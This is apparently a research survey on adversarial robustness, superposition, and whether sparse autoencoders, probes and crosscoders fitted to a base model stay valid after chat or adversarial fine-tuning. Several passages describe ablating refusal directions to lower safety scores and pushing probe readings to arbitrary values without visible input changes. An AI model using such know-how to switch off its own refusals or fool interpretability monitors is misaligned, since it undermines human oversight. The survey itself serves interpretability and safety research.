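In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already constructed a problem in which relying on such features improves a classifier's accuracy. One input number, either +1 or −1, matches the label $y$ 95% of the time. The other $d$ numbers each have mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.04$, each of these is almost useless alone, but their average has mean $0.04y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is nearly always right. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.08 can move that mean to $-0.04y$, which makes the sign nearly always wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A linear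 classifier trained adversarially is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, the same accuracy as using the first number alone.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building new training sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They attacked each training picture until a standard classifier assigned it to the next class on the list, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the pictures just look mislabelled, with dogs called frogs. A new classifier trained on them got 43.7% of the ordinary test pictures right, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training pictures consistently matched the wrong label, so the classifier must have learned from the invisible changes. Choosing the new labels at random gave 63.3%, but this is weaker evidence because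 the attacks can then leak a little visible information about the new label.

They also tried to remove the non-robust features. They adversarially trained a classifier and recorded its activations in the penultimate layer, the last before the output. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations. The rebuilt picture should keep the features the robust classifier used, while anything else in it has no systematic relation to the label. They then trained new classifiers on the rebuilt pictures without attacks. As a control, they repeated the process with a standard classifier's activations.

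| Training method and pictures | Accuracy without attack | Under attack, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Under attack, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from a standard classifier | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from a robust classifier | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

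Filtering the data alone gave a good deal of robustness, though much less than adversarial training. This is strong evidence that non-robust features contribute to adversarial vulnerability. They are not the only possible cause, and Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed attacks that don't use them.

Adversarial training need not remove a non-robust feature completely. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two Gaussian classes with means $\pm\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, for which the standard classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Robust training learns the same means but replaces $\Sigma$ with

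$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attacker's limit grows. As an illustration, take $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ and variances of 1 and 0.01. The standard classifier puts 20 times as much weight on the second coordinate as on the first. With $\lambda = 10$ the ratio falls to about 1.7, so the classifier still uses the fragile coordinate, only much less. If a language model behaved similarly, a probe that had picked up a non-robust pattern before adversarial training might still read something afterwards, but the pattern would have less influence on the model's behaviour.

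### Representations that look more meaningful

If adversarial training suppresses patterns people can't see, the patterns that remain should be easier to recognise. Tsipras and colleagues checked this by displaying the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would affect the loss most. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs from ImageNet grouped into a few broad classes. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers also attacked the ImageNet pictures with changes up to 40 times larger than those used in training. When the network was adversarially trained, the altered picture often looked like an object of another class. These are judgements by eye, and the researchers call the gradient experiments "only exploratory".

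Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at activations instead. They adjusted one picture until its penultimate-layer activations matched those of another:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

Researchers adjusted one picture so that its activations at one layer would match those of a second picture. In a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, they could match the activations almost exactly without visibly changing the first picture. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a close match required changes far larger than those used in training, and the adjusted picture came to resemble the second. Because a probe's score depends only on activations, an attacker could give a probe at that layer of the standard network almost any score without visibly changing the picture.

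Individual coordinates were also easier to interpret in the robust network. When Engstrom and colleagues altered different pictures or noise to maximise one coordinate of its representation, the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes, appeared each time. With the standard network, the resulting images mostly resembled the starting point or had no clear meaning. The evidence is again largely visual and concerns a single layer. The two networks were also separate models, so the comparison doesn't show whether a coordinate keeps its meaning when someone trains the same network further.

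### Different architectures, similar representations

More direct evidence on stability comes from comparing networks with each other. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, found that the representations of different architectures become more alike as the networks become more robust. They used a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $R$ and $R'$ contain the activations of two networks, with one row per image, one column per neuron, and each column centred on zero. Then

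$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^\top R\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F\,\|R'^\top R'\|_F}$$

which is between 0 and 1.

On ordinary pictures this score can be misleadingly high. Jones gives an example in *a better index of similarity*, a blog post about the work: if one network detects cats' ears and another detects their tails, the two look similar because most pictures with ears also have tails. Jones and colleagues therefore rebuilt pictures from one network's activations, much as Ilyas and colleagues had, so that only the features this network used were likely to remain. Nine standard architectures trained on ImageNet had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary pictures and much lower scores on rebuilt ones. Making an architecture more robust raised its similarity to every other architecture, including non-robust ones. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues independently developed the same kind of test in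 *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022). They found that adversarial training made architectures more similar to each other on CIFAR-10, and also made a network trained on CIFAR-10 more similar to one trained on the hundred-class CIFAR-100.

A later retest supports only part of this. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared networks using four similarity measures and three datasets. On rebuilt pictures, similarity rose with robustness in every case. On ordinary pictures, it rose clearly for the full ImageNet but not consistently for a 100-class subset or for CIFAR-10, and the networks' predictions agreed less often as robustness increased. Replacing the output layers of the most robust ImageNet networks with newly trained ones increased agreement, except in some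 pairs involving the weak ResNet18. So the representations had more in common than the original output layers used.

All four measures also ignore rotation, so high similarity in these studies is evidence about refitted tools and says little about frozen ones.

The results give some reason to expect findings made after robust training to last longer than findings made before it. If the robustness requirement leaves few good solutions, another round of training with the same requirement has less room to change the representation. The first round would also have removed much of the influence of non-robust patterns that a probe might have relied on. But the researchers compared separately trained networks. They did not fit a tool to a robust network, train that network again and retest the tool. A second round may also use a new kind of attack, which would change the robustness requirement.

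### The interference account

The rival explanation puts the weakness in how a network stores features. A feature here is a concept with its own direction in activation space, as in the superposition hypothesis. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ can't all be perpendicular. Suppose an activation is $\mathbf{h} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i$, with each direction scaled to length one. Reading feature $j$ then gives

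$$\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, \mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{v}_i$$

The sum on the right is interference. It usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly at the same time. For example, if 100 features each overlap with $\mathbf{v}_j$ by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 1 to the reading of feature $j$.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed, and that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much this explains about real networks.

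Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) later tested the mechanism in more detail in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small linear networks that compressed the input through a narrow layer before choosing a class, and derived the best attack from the overlaps between class directions. Attacks found by ordinary gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the derived ones. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

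In larger image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the overlaps also predicted which other classes an attack would affect, with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer before the output had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause vulnerability, and it may well be a minor factor in networks with more dimensions than they need.

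The two explanations can both be partly right. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that interference could explain the mislabelled-picture experiment if the attacked pictures carry interfering combinations of features that are also useful on ordinary pictures.

### What interference implies for an old dictionary

The explanations have different implications for an SAE fitted before adversarial training. If the classifier is vulnerable because it relies on non-robust patterns, latents for those patterns should lose influence, while the others could stay much as they were. If it is vulnerable because its features interfere, training has to reduce the overlap between them, either by storing fewer features or by moving their directions apart. Moving the directions would also affect latents for robust, easily recognised concepts. A frozen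 SAE should then reconstruct activations worse, because its directions no longer match the model's, while an SAE fitted to the new model should reconstruct that model's activations better than the old SAE reconstructed the old model's.

Stevinson and colleagues found that how a network arranges its feature directions depends partly on which features occur together in the data. Attacks activate features in combinations that natural data never produces, so training on attacked inputs could plausibly favour a different arrangement. The researchers leave the effect of adversarial training itself to future work.

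Gorton and Lewis tested part of the prediction. In toy networks storing 100 features in 20 dimensions, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they compared in detail, the standard network had about twice as much interference on average as the robust one, but the pattern of which features overlapped looked very similar in both. This similarity doesn't show that an old dictionary would still work, because Gorton and Lewis trained the robust networks from scratch, and the overlaps would stay the same even if all the feature directions rotated together.

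Gorton and Lewis also fitted separate SAEs to versions of ResNet18 with different levels of robustness. The SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. This agrees with the prediction for refitted dictionaries, though it is only indirect evidence of less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but robust networks may instead discard information, leaving activations that vary in fewer dimensions and are easier to reconstruct. Fewer dimensions need not mean less interference. When Stevinson and colleagues used stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, activations varied in fewer dimensions and interference predicted the attacks better.

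Neither group applied a standard network's dictionary to an adversarially trained successor, so neither tested the prediction about frozen dictionaries. As with probes, such a test would have to use the same kind of input for both networks, clean or attacked, because Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack raised the average number of active latents in the last stage of ResNet18 from 126 to 351.

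### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers often trained these robust networks from scratch, with attacks throughout, while a language model gets a short adversarial fine-tuning after long pretraining. This could make old findings more durable, because fine-tuning starts from the model's existing directions and may not move them far. But it could also leave many non-robust patterns in place. The model would then not reach the common representation seen in robust image networks, and later rounds would still have many patterns to change.

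Attacks on image classifiers and language models also differ in how they relate to human perception, which affects interpretability. Tsipras and colleagues attribute the more meaningful gradients to the choice of attack. People ignore tiny pixel changes, they argue, so a network that learns to ignore them becomes more like human vision. Perturbations to a language model's activations, as in LAT, have no such connection. Text attacks are often easy to see, and some change what the request means. A model can learn to refuse despite them without its features becoming easier for people to recognise.

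## Do dictionaries of features carry over from base to fine-tuned models?

Researchers have many times fit an SAE to a base language model and applied it, unchanged, to a model fine-tuned from it. Most of these tests use chat models rather than adversarially trained ones. To judge how much fine-tuning has changed the features, one first needs to know how much two dictionaries fit to the same model differ.

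### Two dictionaries for the same model

A latent in a base model's SAE may have no counterpart in the chat model's SAE even if fine-tuning didn't remove the concept, because two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, and varied only the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents per dictionary, two SAEs shared only about 30% of their latents. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents, they shared 42%.

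To match the latents, Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing. If the columns of $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two sets of decoder directions, scaled to length one, the algorithm finds the permutation matrix $P$ that maximises

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(P^\top D_1^\top D_2\big)$$

which is the sum of the cosines between paired directions. They then repeat the search with the encoder vectors, which determine when a latent fires. A latent counts as shared if both searches give it the same partner and the cosine is at least 0.7 each time. The cosines fall into two groups, one high and one low, so this cutoff is less arbitrary than it looks. Simply taking each latent's nearest neighbour gives almost the same percentage.

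Many of the unmatched latents are meaningful. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. The closest latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to single characters inside words. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one, so a missing latent is not in itself evidence of drift.

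However, the noise floor depends on how the SAEs are built and trained. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with the L1 sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest latents. Earlier work on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty, had found more than 90% of latents in common. Comparing separately trained SAEs before and after fine-tuning therefore requires a second SAE for the original model, trained with the same settings and a new seed. Reusing the seed can make dictionaries look more alike. Paulo and Belrose suspect this affected an earlier study that matched latents across layers of Gemma 2, because its SAEs all started from the same random seed.

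Keeping the old dictionary frozen avoids the matching problem, since latent 512 is then the same latent in both models.

### Reconstructing a chat model with a base model's dictionary

The first well-known test of this came from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. For each of three model pairs, they trained one SAE on a middle layer of the base model and another on the same layer of the chat model. Both SAEs learned from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The researchers then replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. If $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with reconstructions and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with the activations set to zero, the share of loss recovered is

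$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

They also measured explained variance, which is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and negative for one worse than always guessing the average activation.

| Model pair | SAE from | Activations from | Increase in loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | base | base | 0.12 | 98.7% | 68.1% |
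| Mistral-7B | base | chat | 0.10 | 98.9% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | chat | chat | 0.08 | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base | base | 0.36 | 96.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base | chat | 0.24 | 97.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat | chat | 0.43 | 95.8% | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | base | 0.45 | 95.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | chat | 6.99 | 25.3% | −1,499% |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat | chat | 0.06 | 99.4% | 79.1% |

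For Mistral and Qwen, the base SAE recovers nearly as much of the loss as the chat SAE, or more. But loss recovered is a lenient measure. Setting Mistral's activations to zero raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so a reconstruction that added a full unit of loss would still recover 88%. The difference is clearer in explained variance, which is lower with the base SAE by 8 percentage points for Mistral and 17 for Qwen.

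Oddly, Qwen's base SAE explains less variance than its chat SAE but harms prediction less. The test text may be the reason, since the Qwen chat model predicts the Pile worse than its base model does, with a loss of 2.99 against 2.29. The base SAE can only output directions learned from the base model, so it may pull the chat model back towards the base model and improve its predictions on this kind of text. If so, part of the good score comes from undoing the fine-tuning, and loss is a poor test of whether a dictionary still describes a safety-trained model.

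On Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions, the base SAE explained 49.7% of the variance and the chat SAE 54.4%. Both figures are well below those for the Pile, so the kind of text mattered more here than which model the SAE came from.

The table also leaves out activations with unusually large norms, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start-of-text token and at newlines. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the base SAE's explained variance on the Mistral chat model fell from 60.9% to 32.2%.

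Gemma v1 2B is the one outright failure. The weights of its base and chat versions differ unusually widely compared with other pairs, which may explain the failure, but this is only one case. As Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) note in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, a follow-up by Kutsyk and colleagues (2024) also found that transfer depends on the language model. Kutsyk and colleagues studied a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code. For Mistral, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning was 0.96, and the correlation between a typical latent's activity in the two models was also 0.96. For Gemma, the average cosine similarity was 0.67 and the correlation 0.39, although about a tenth of the sampled latents still correlated above 0.8. The Python model was fine-tuned from Gemma's chat version, so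 it was two training stages away from the model the SAE was fitted to. The experiment doesn't show how much damage each stage did, but Kissane and colleagues' result suggests that the first alone was enough to break the dictionary.

Repairing a dictionary can take far less data than training a new one. Kissane and colleagues continued training the Mistral base SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with 800 million for an SAE from scratch. With the large-norm activations included, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the chat SAE's 69.4%. They did not try this on Gemma, where it was most needed, or check whether the repaired SAE's latents were as interpretable. This is worth checking because Gupte and colleagues proved that a dictionary can keep its reconstruction quality while every direction in it changes.

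These tests cover middle or fairly early layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares six depths in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked text rather than writing strictly from left to right. An SAE from the base version worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as one trained on that version, except at the deepest layer tested. Chopra's fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B also changed most at the latest layer examined. Reusing a dictionary is therefore riskier at late layers.

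Reinforcement learning may not change the most common latents much either. *SAEPO* (2026) reports that after training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics or code, 94.3 to 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active latents were still among the top 1,000 on the same text. This compares only how often latents fire, so a latent could stay on the list while firing on quite different tokens. A latent for something rare, such as a particular kind of attack, would probably not be on the list.

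### The same latents on new inputs

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a larger test and looked at which latents fire. They used six model pairs, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each base model, they trained TopK SAEs at about 35%, 55% and 75% depth. Each SAE has 65,536 latents, with 100 active at a time.

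Galichin and colleagues measured the effect of changing the text separately from the effect of changing the model. Moving from web text to chat text with the base model increased unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model on the same chat text added another 2 to 3, so most of the total loss of 7 to 8 points came from the text. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little at either step, which the researchers attribute to large amounts of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. Someone who tests an old SAE on a safety-trained model using jailbreak prompts could easily mistake a loss caused by the prompts for an effect of the training.

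Kissane and colleagues had explained the success of transfer by the similarity of the activations. Galichin and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through both models and selected those where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, which were about 13 to 17% of tokens depending on depth. On these they computed

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \mathrm{SAE}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}})\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

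with averages over tokens above and below the line. A value below 1 means that the base SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation is. The values were between 0.3 and 0.7. That is not a demanding test, since they had picked tokens where the denominator is large, but it does show that the old dictionary can describe some activations the base model did not produce on that text.

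On the same tokens, the overlap between the sets of active latents was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, roughly 18 to 67 were the same. Galichin and colleagues call this change feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts and changes when they become active. As with Chopra's measurements, the figures are not compared with the effect of random disturbances of the same size, and they describe only the tokens that changed most.

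#### What happened to refusal

The refusal study in *Feature Drift* is more informative because it connects the latents to behaviour. Galichin and colleagues computed a refusal direction at layer 15 of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, using difference of means. They then used the base SAE to find latents that were more active on harmful than on harmless instructions, once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. The two sets of top 64 latents had only 5 in common.

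To test whether these latents are related to refusal, they approximated the refusal direction with a positively weighted sum of the selected latents' directions. They ablated this approximation while the chat model answered 100 harmful requests, and added it to the model's activations on 100 harmless ones. A classifier scored whether the answers to the harmful requests were safe.

| 64 latents selected on | Cosine with refusal direction | Safety score after ablation | Refusal of harmless requests after addition |
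|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 0.1 | about 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | about 0.7 | under 5% |

The safety score without intervention was 1.0, and ablating the original refusal direction lowered it about as far as the chat selection did. So a dictionary fitted before the model learned to refuse contained directions that could control refusal. But a researcher who had labelled the "harmful request" latents on the base model and kept monitoring them would have been monitoring almost entirely the wrong latents.

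Two things weaken this conclusion. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 latents account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, and it isn't clear why ablating such a rough approximation works as well as ablating the direction itself. Also, the chat selection controlled refusal well only with 32 or more latents, where its cosine reached 0.44. The base selection never reached that cosine, so a poorer fit may explain some of its failure.

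The prompts also differed. The base model has no chat template (the fixed text that marks turns in a conversation), so the researchers read its activations at a newline after the bare instruction, and the chat model's at the end of the template. The figure of 5 in 64 therefore reflects both fine-tuning and the difference in format. Running the chat model on the bare format as well would have helped separate the two effects.

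The SAE's training text probably matters too. Galichin and colleagues trained theirs on web text, and they cite Kissane and colleagues' earlier finding that base-model SAEs trained on chat-focused data can approximate refusal directions. Chen and colleagues describe the same work as finding that SAEs trained on the Pile miss the refusal latent. A better dictionary might therefore have given a closer approximation and perhaps more overlap.

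#### Reconstruction and meaning

A latent's label is a claim about which inputs activate it. Reconstruction error doesn't test that claim, because it measures only how closely a combination of latents adds up to the activation. If a latent labeled "insults" starts to fire on requests for medical advice, the reconstruction error can fall even though the label is now wrong.

The extra loss from inserting an SAE can fall even when its reconstructions stay exactly the same. Chen and colleagues froze a set of SAEs and fine-tuned the language model around them with LoRA, which adds small low-rank matrices to the weights. For the published Gemma 2 SAEs, they changed only the layers after the SAE, so the activations and their reconstructions stayed the same. The extra loss still fell by 30 to 55%, because the later layers had adapted to the SAE's errors. A developer could fine-tune a new version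 of a model this way to keep using a dictionary that took a lot of compute to train. A low extra loss is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary describes the activations well.

Latents can also change early in training. In the model that Chopra trained to refuse, most of the fall in latent similarity at layer 22 happened within the first 400 of the 2,000 examples, by which point the cosine was 0.762. If other models behave like this, even a brief round of training could require new labels. Some of the affected latents had no apparent connection with the training task, and this happened under several training objectives, so rechecking only the latents related to refusal would not be safe.

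Rechecking labels against the texts that most activate each latent in the new model is fortunately much cheaper than training a dictionary.

### One dictionary for two models

A frozen dictionary can't contain a direction that only appeared during fine-tuning, unless it happens to have a similar one already. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to look for such directions. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. As Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe it, the encoder takes both activations and computes a single activity $f_j$ for each latent. Each model then has its own decoder:

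$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Since latent $j$ has a direction in each model, there is nothing to match. The lengths of the two directions indicate where it is used:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

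This value is 1 if a latent's base direction has length zero, 0 if its chat direction does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Researchers interpreted latents with a value near 1 as concepts that chat training had introduced.

#### Why shared latents looked new

Minder and colleagues found that many of these "chat-only" latents were artefacts of the sparsity penalty. In the original crosscoder, each latent adds $f_j\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$ to the loss, which causes two problems.

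They call one complete shrinkage. As an illustration, take a latent with activity 1 that should contribute a vector of length $a$ to the base activation. If its base direction has length $n$, the reconstruction error and the penalty together come to

$$(a - n)^2 + \lambda n$$

which is smallest at $n = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. So if the base model uses the concept only weakly, training removes the base direction altogether and the latent looks chat-only.

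The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is no lower for one shared latent than for two separate ones. Suppose that both models represent a concept by a direction of length 1. A single shared latent with activity $f$ adds a penalty of $f(1 + 1) = 2f$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with activity $f$, together add $f + f = 2f$. Training may therefore split the concept into two latents, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in the same direction.

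To detect both problems, they take a supposedly chat-only latent and calculate how strongly it should be added to fit the base model's activations best. If $\mathbf{d}$ is its chat direction and the sums run over texts $x$, the least-squares answer is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2\,\sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

They divide this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation on the base reconstruction and on the reconstruction error shows which of the two problems is responsible.

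In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents failed this test. Most of the chat-only latents passed in a version trained with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and allows only a fixed number of active latents across a batch. This limit discourages splitting a shared concept, because a split concept uses two of the allowed latents instead of one.

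The better latents also matter more for behaviour. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result and measured how far the output was from the chat model's usual output. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ into a top and bottom half by $\Delta_j$. Over the first nine tokens they measured in each answer, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. With the older penalty, ranking by $\Delta_j$ did not identify the more important latents. Using every latent closed 78% of the gap for those early tokens but only 59% for whole answers, so the crosscoder still missed much of what chat training had changed.

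#### New latents or new uses

Several of the chat-only latents relate to refusal. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, and another fires on stereotypes. This seems to contradict *Feature Drift*, which found that directions from the base model's dictionary were enough to control refusal at a nearby layer of the same model pair.

The two results may be compatible. A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation shared by both models. If a direction exists in the base model but becomes active on harmful requests only after chat training, the latent helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations on those requests, so it will look chat-only even though the direction is old. Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation that their method can't distinguish a new latent from an existing one that has started to fire on other inputs. A "chat-only" label therefore doesn't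 show that an old SAE has no direction for the concept.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, used crosscoders to compare training methods. They trained three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with each of six kinds of preference optimisation, then measured the angle between each latent's directions before and after training. Proximal policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning, largely preserved the original directions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rotated shared directions in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, and a linear probe then separated preferred from rejected answers less well. This is a little worrying for adversarial fine-tuning, because defences such as SecPO use DPO to update weights. But the effects varied between model families, so the result may not apply to other models.

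#### Small changes

Crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model in one specific respect. The change affects few activations and adds little to the reconstruction error, so the limited number of active latents goes to what the models have in common. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference between the fine-tuned activation $\mathbf{b}$ and the original one $\mathbf{a}$:

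$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{z}_\Delta\big\|^2$$

$W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the two decoders. The vector $\mathbf{z}_\Delta$ contains only the latents reserved for differences (80% of the dictionary), so the shared latents can't represent the change. Part of the training text consists of ordinary prompts with answers from either model, since differences are likely to show up there.

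They tested the method on ten models deliberately given an unusual trait, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. In all ten, at least one of the three top-ranked latents could be linked to the trait by steering and by the texts that activated it. With ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, this was true of at most five. In the models trained on harmful advice, one of the latents also controlled refusal, and steering with it worked in the original model too, which is more evidence that fine-tuning often uses directions already present in the original model.

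Delta-Crosscoders are built to find small differences between models, so they might also find differences that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked this by training one on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means that a latent's directions in the two models are equally long, all the reserved latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect on behaviour. This control is useful for any comparison of this kind, but it doesn't remove the seed problem. A second crosscoder with different initial weights may well divide the same change into different latents.

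A dictionary could cover several rounds of training if it were extended to more than two versions of the model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this for checkpoints from pretraining. Training the crosscoder took about 6 hours on one GPU for two checkpoints and 12 for three. A crosscoder for $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would give each latent three directions to compare, but it would have to be retrained after every round.

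### No test of adversarial training

None of these model pairs isolates adversarial training. A chat model differs from its base model in many ways, and any training against attacks is mixed in with other training. The fine-tuning runs with a single objective used preferences, mathematics, code, false facts or, in Chopra's case, harmful requests without attacks. Two non-exhaustive searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no study that applied an SAE to a language model before and after adversarial training.

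A short adversarial fine-tuning run often changes the weights less than full chat training does, so an SAE trained on the original model may well reconstruct the new activations acceptably. The latents for harmful requests and refusal are less likely to keep their meaning, since the training directly targets them. To test this, one could fine-tune two copies of a model to refuse the same harmful requests, using the same number of training steps but attacking only one copy during training. The original SAE could then be run on all three models with the same ordinary and adversarial prompts. If the two copies differ in which latents fire by more than two repeats of the ordinary training do, the extra difference would be due to the attacks.

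## Truthfulness and refusal directions across stages of post-training

A direction for one named concept is easier to follow through training than a dictionary, which covers thousands of concepts at once and makes it hard to say exactly what changed. Some developers release enough intermediate models to track one this way. Post-training follows pretraining and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training such as DPO often comes next, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning.

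### Truthfulness transfers, refusal mostly doesn't

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model, and Tulu-3-SFT, another developer's supervised fine-tune of the same base. Instruct was not trained from Tulu, so comparing the two doesn't show how a model changes over a single training run.

Each truthfulness probe used as its weights the difference of means between true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". It was fitted on five topics and tested on a sixth. Frozen probes from the base model came within 4 percentage points of the later models' own probes on every topic and did slightly better in 8 of 12 comparisons.

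Steering also transferred. The researchers added or subtracted the direction to flip the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and measured the resulting change in probability as a share of the largest possible change. In Instruct, the model's own direction achieved 62 to 88% of the maximum, and the base model's direction achieved 66 to 90%. Results for Mistral-7B were similar. The statements are short and unambiguous, so this is evidence about simple factual truth and not about, for example, whether a model is deceiving someone.

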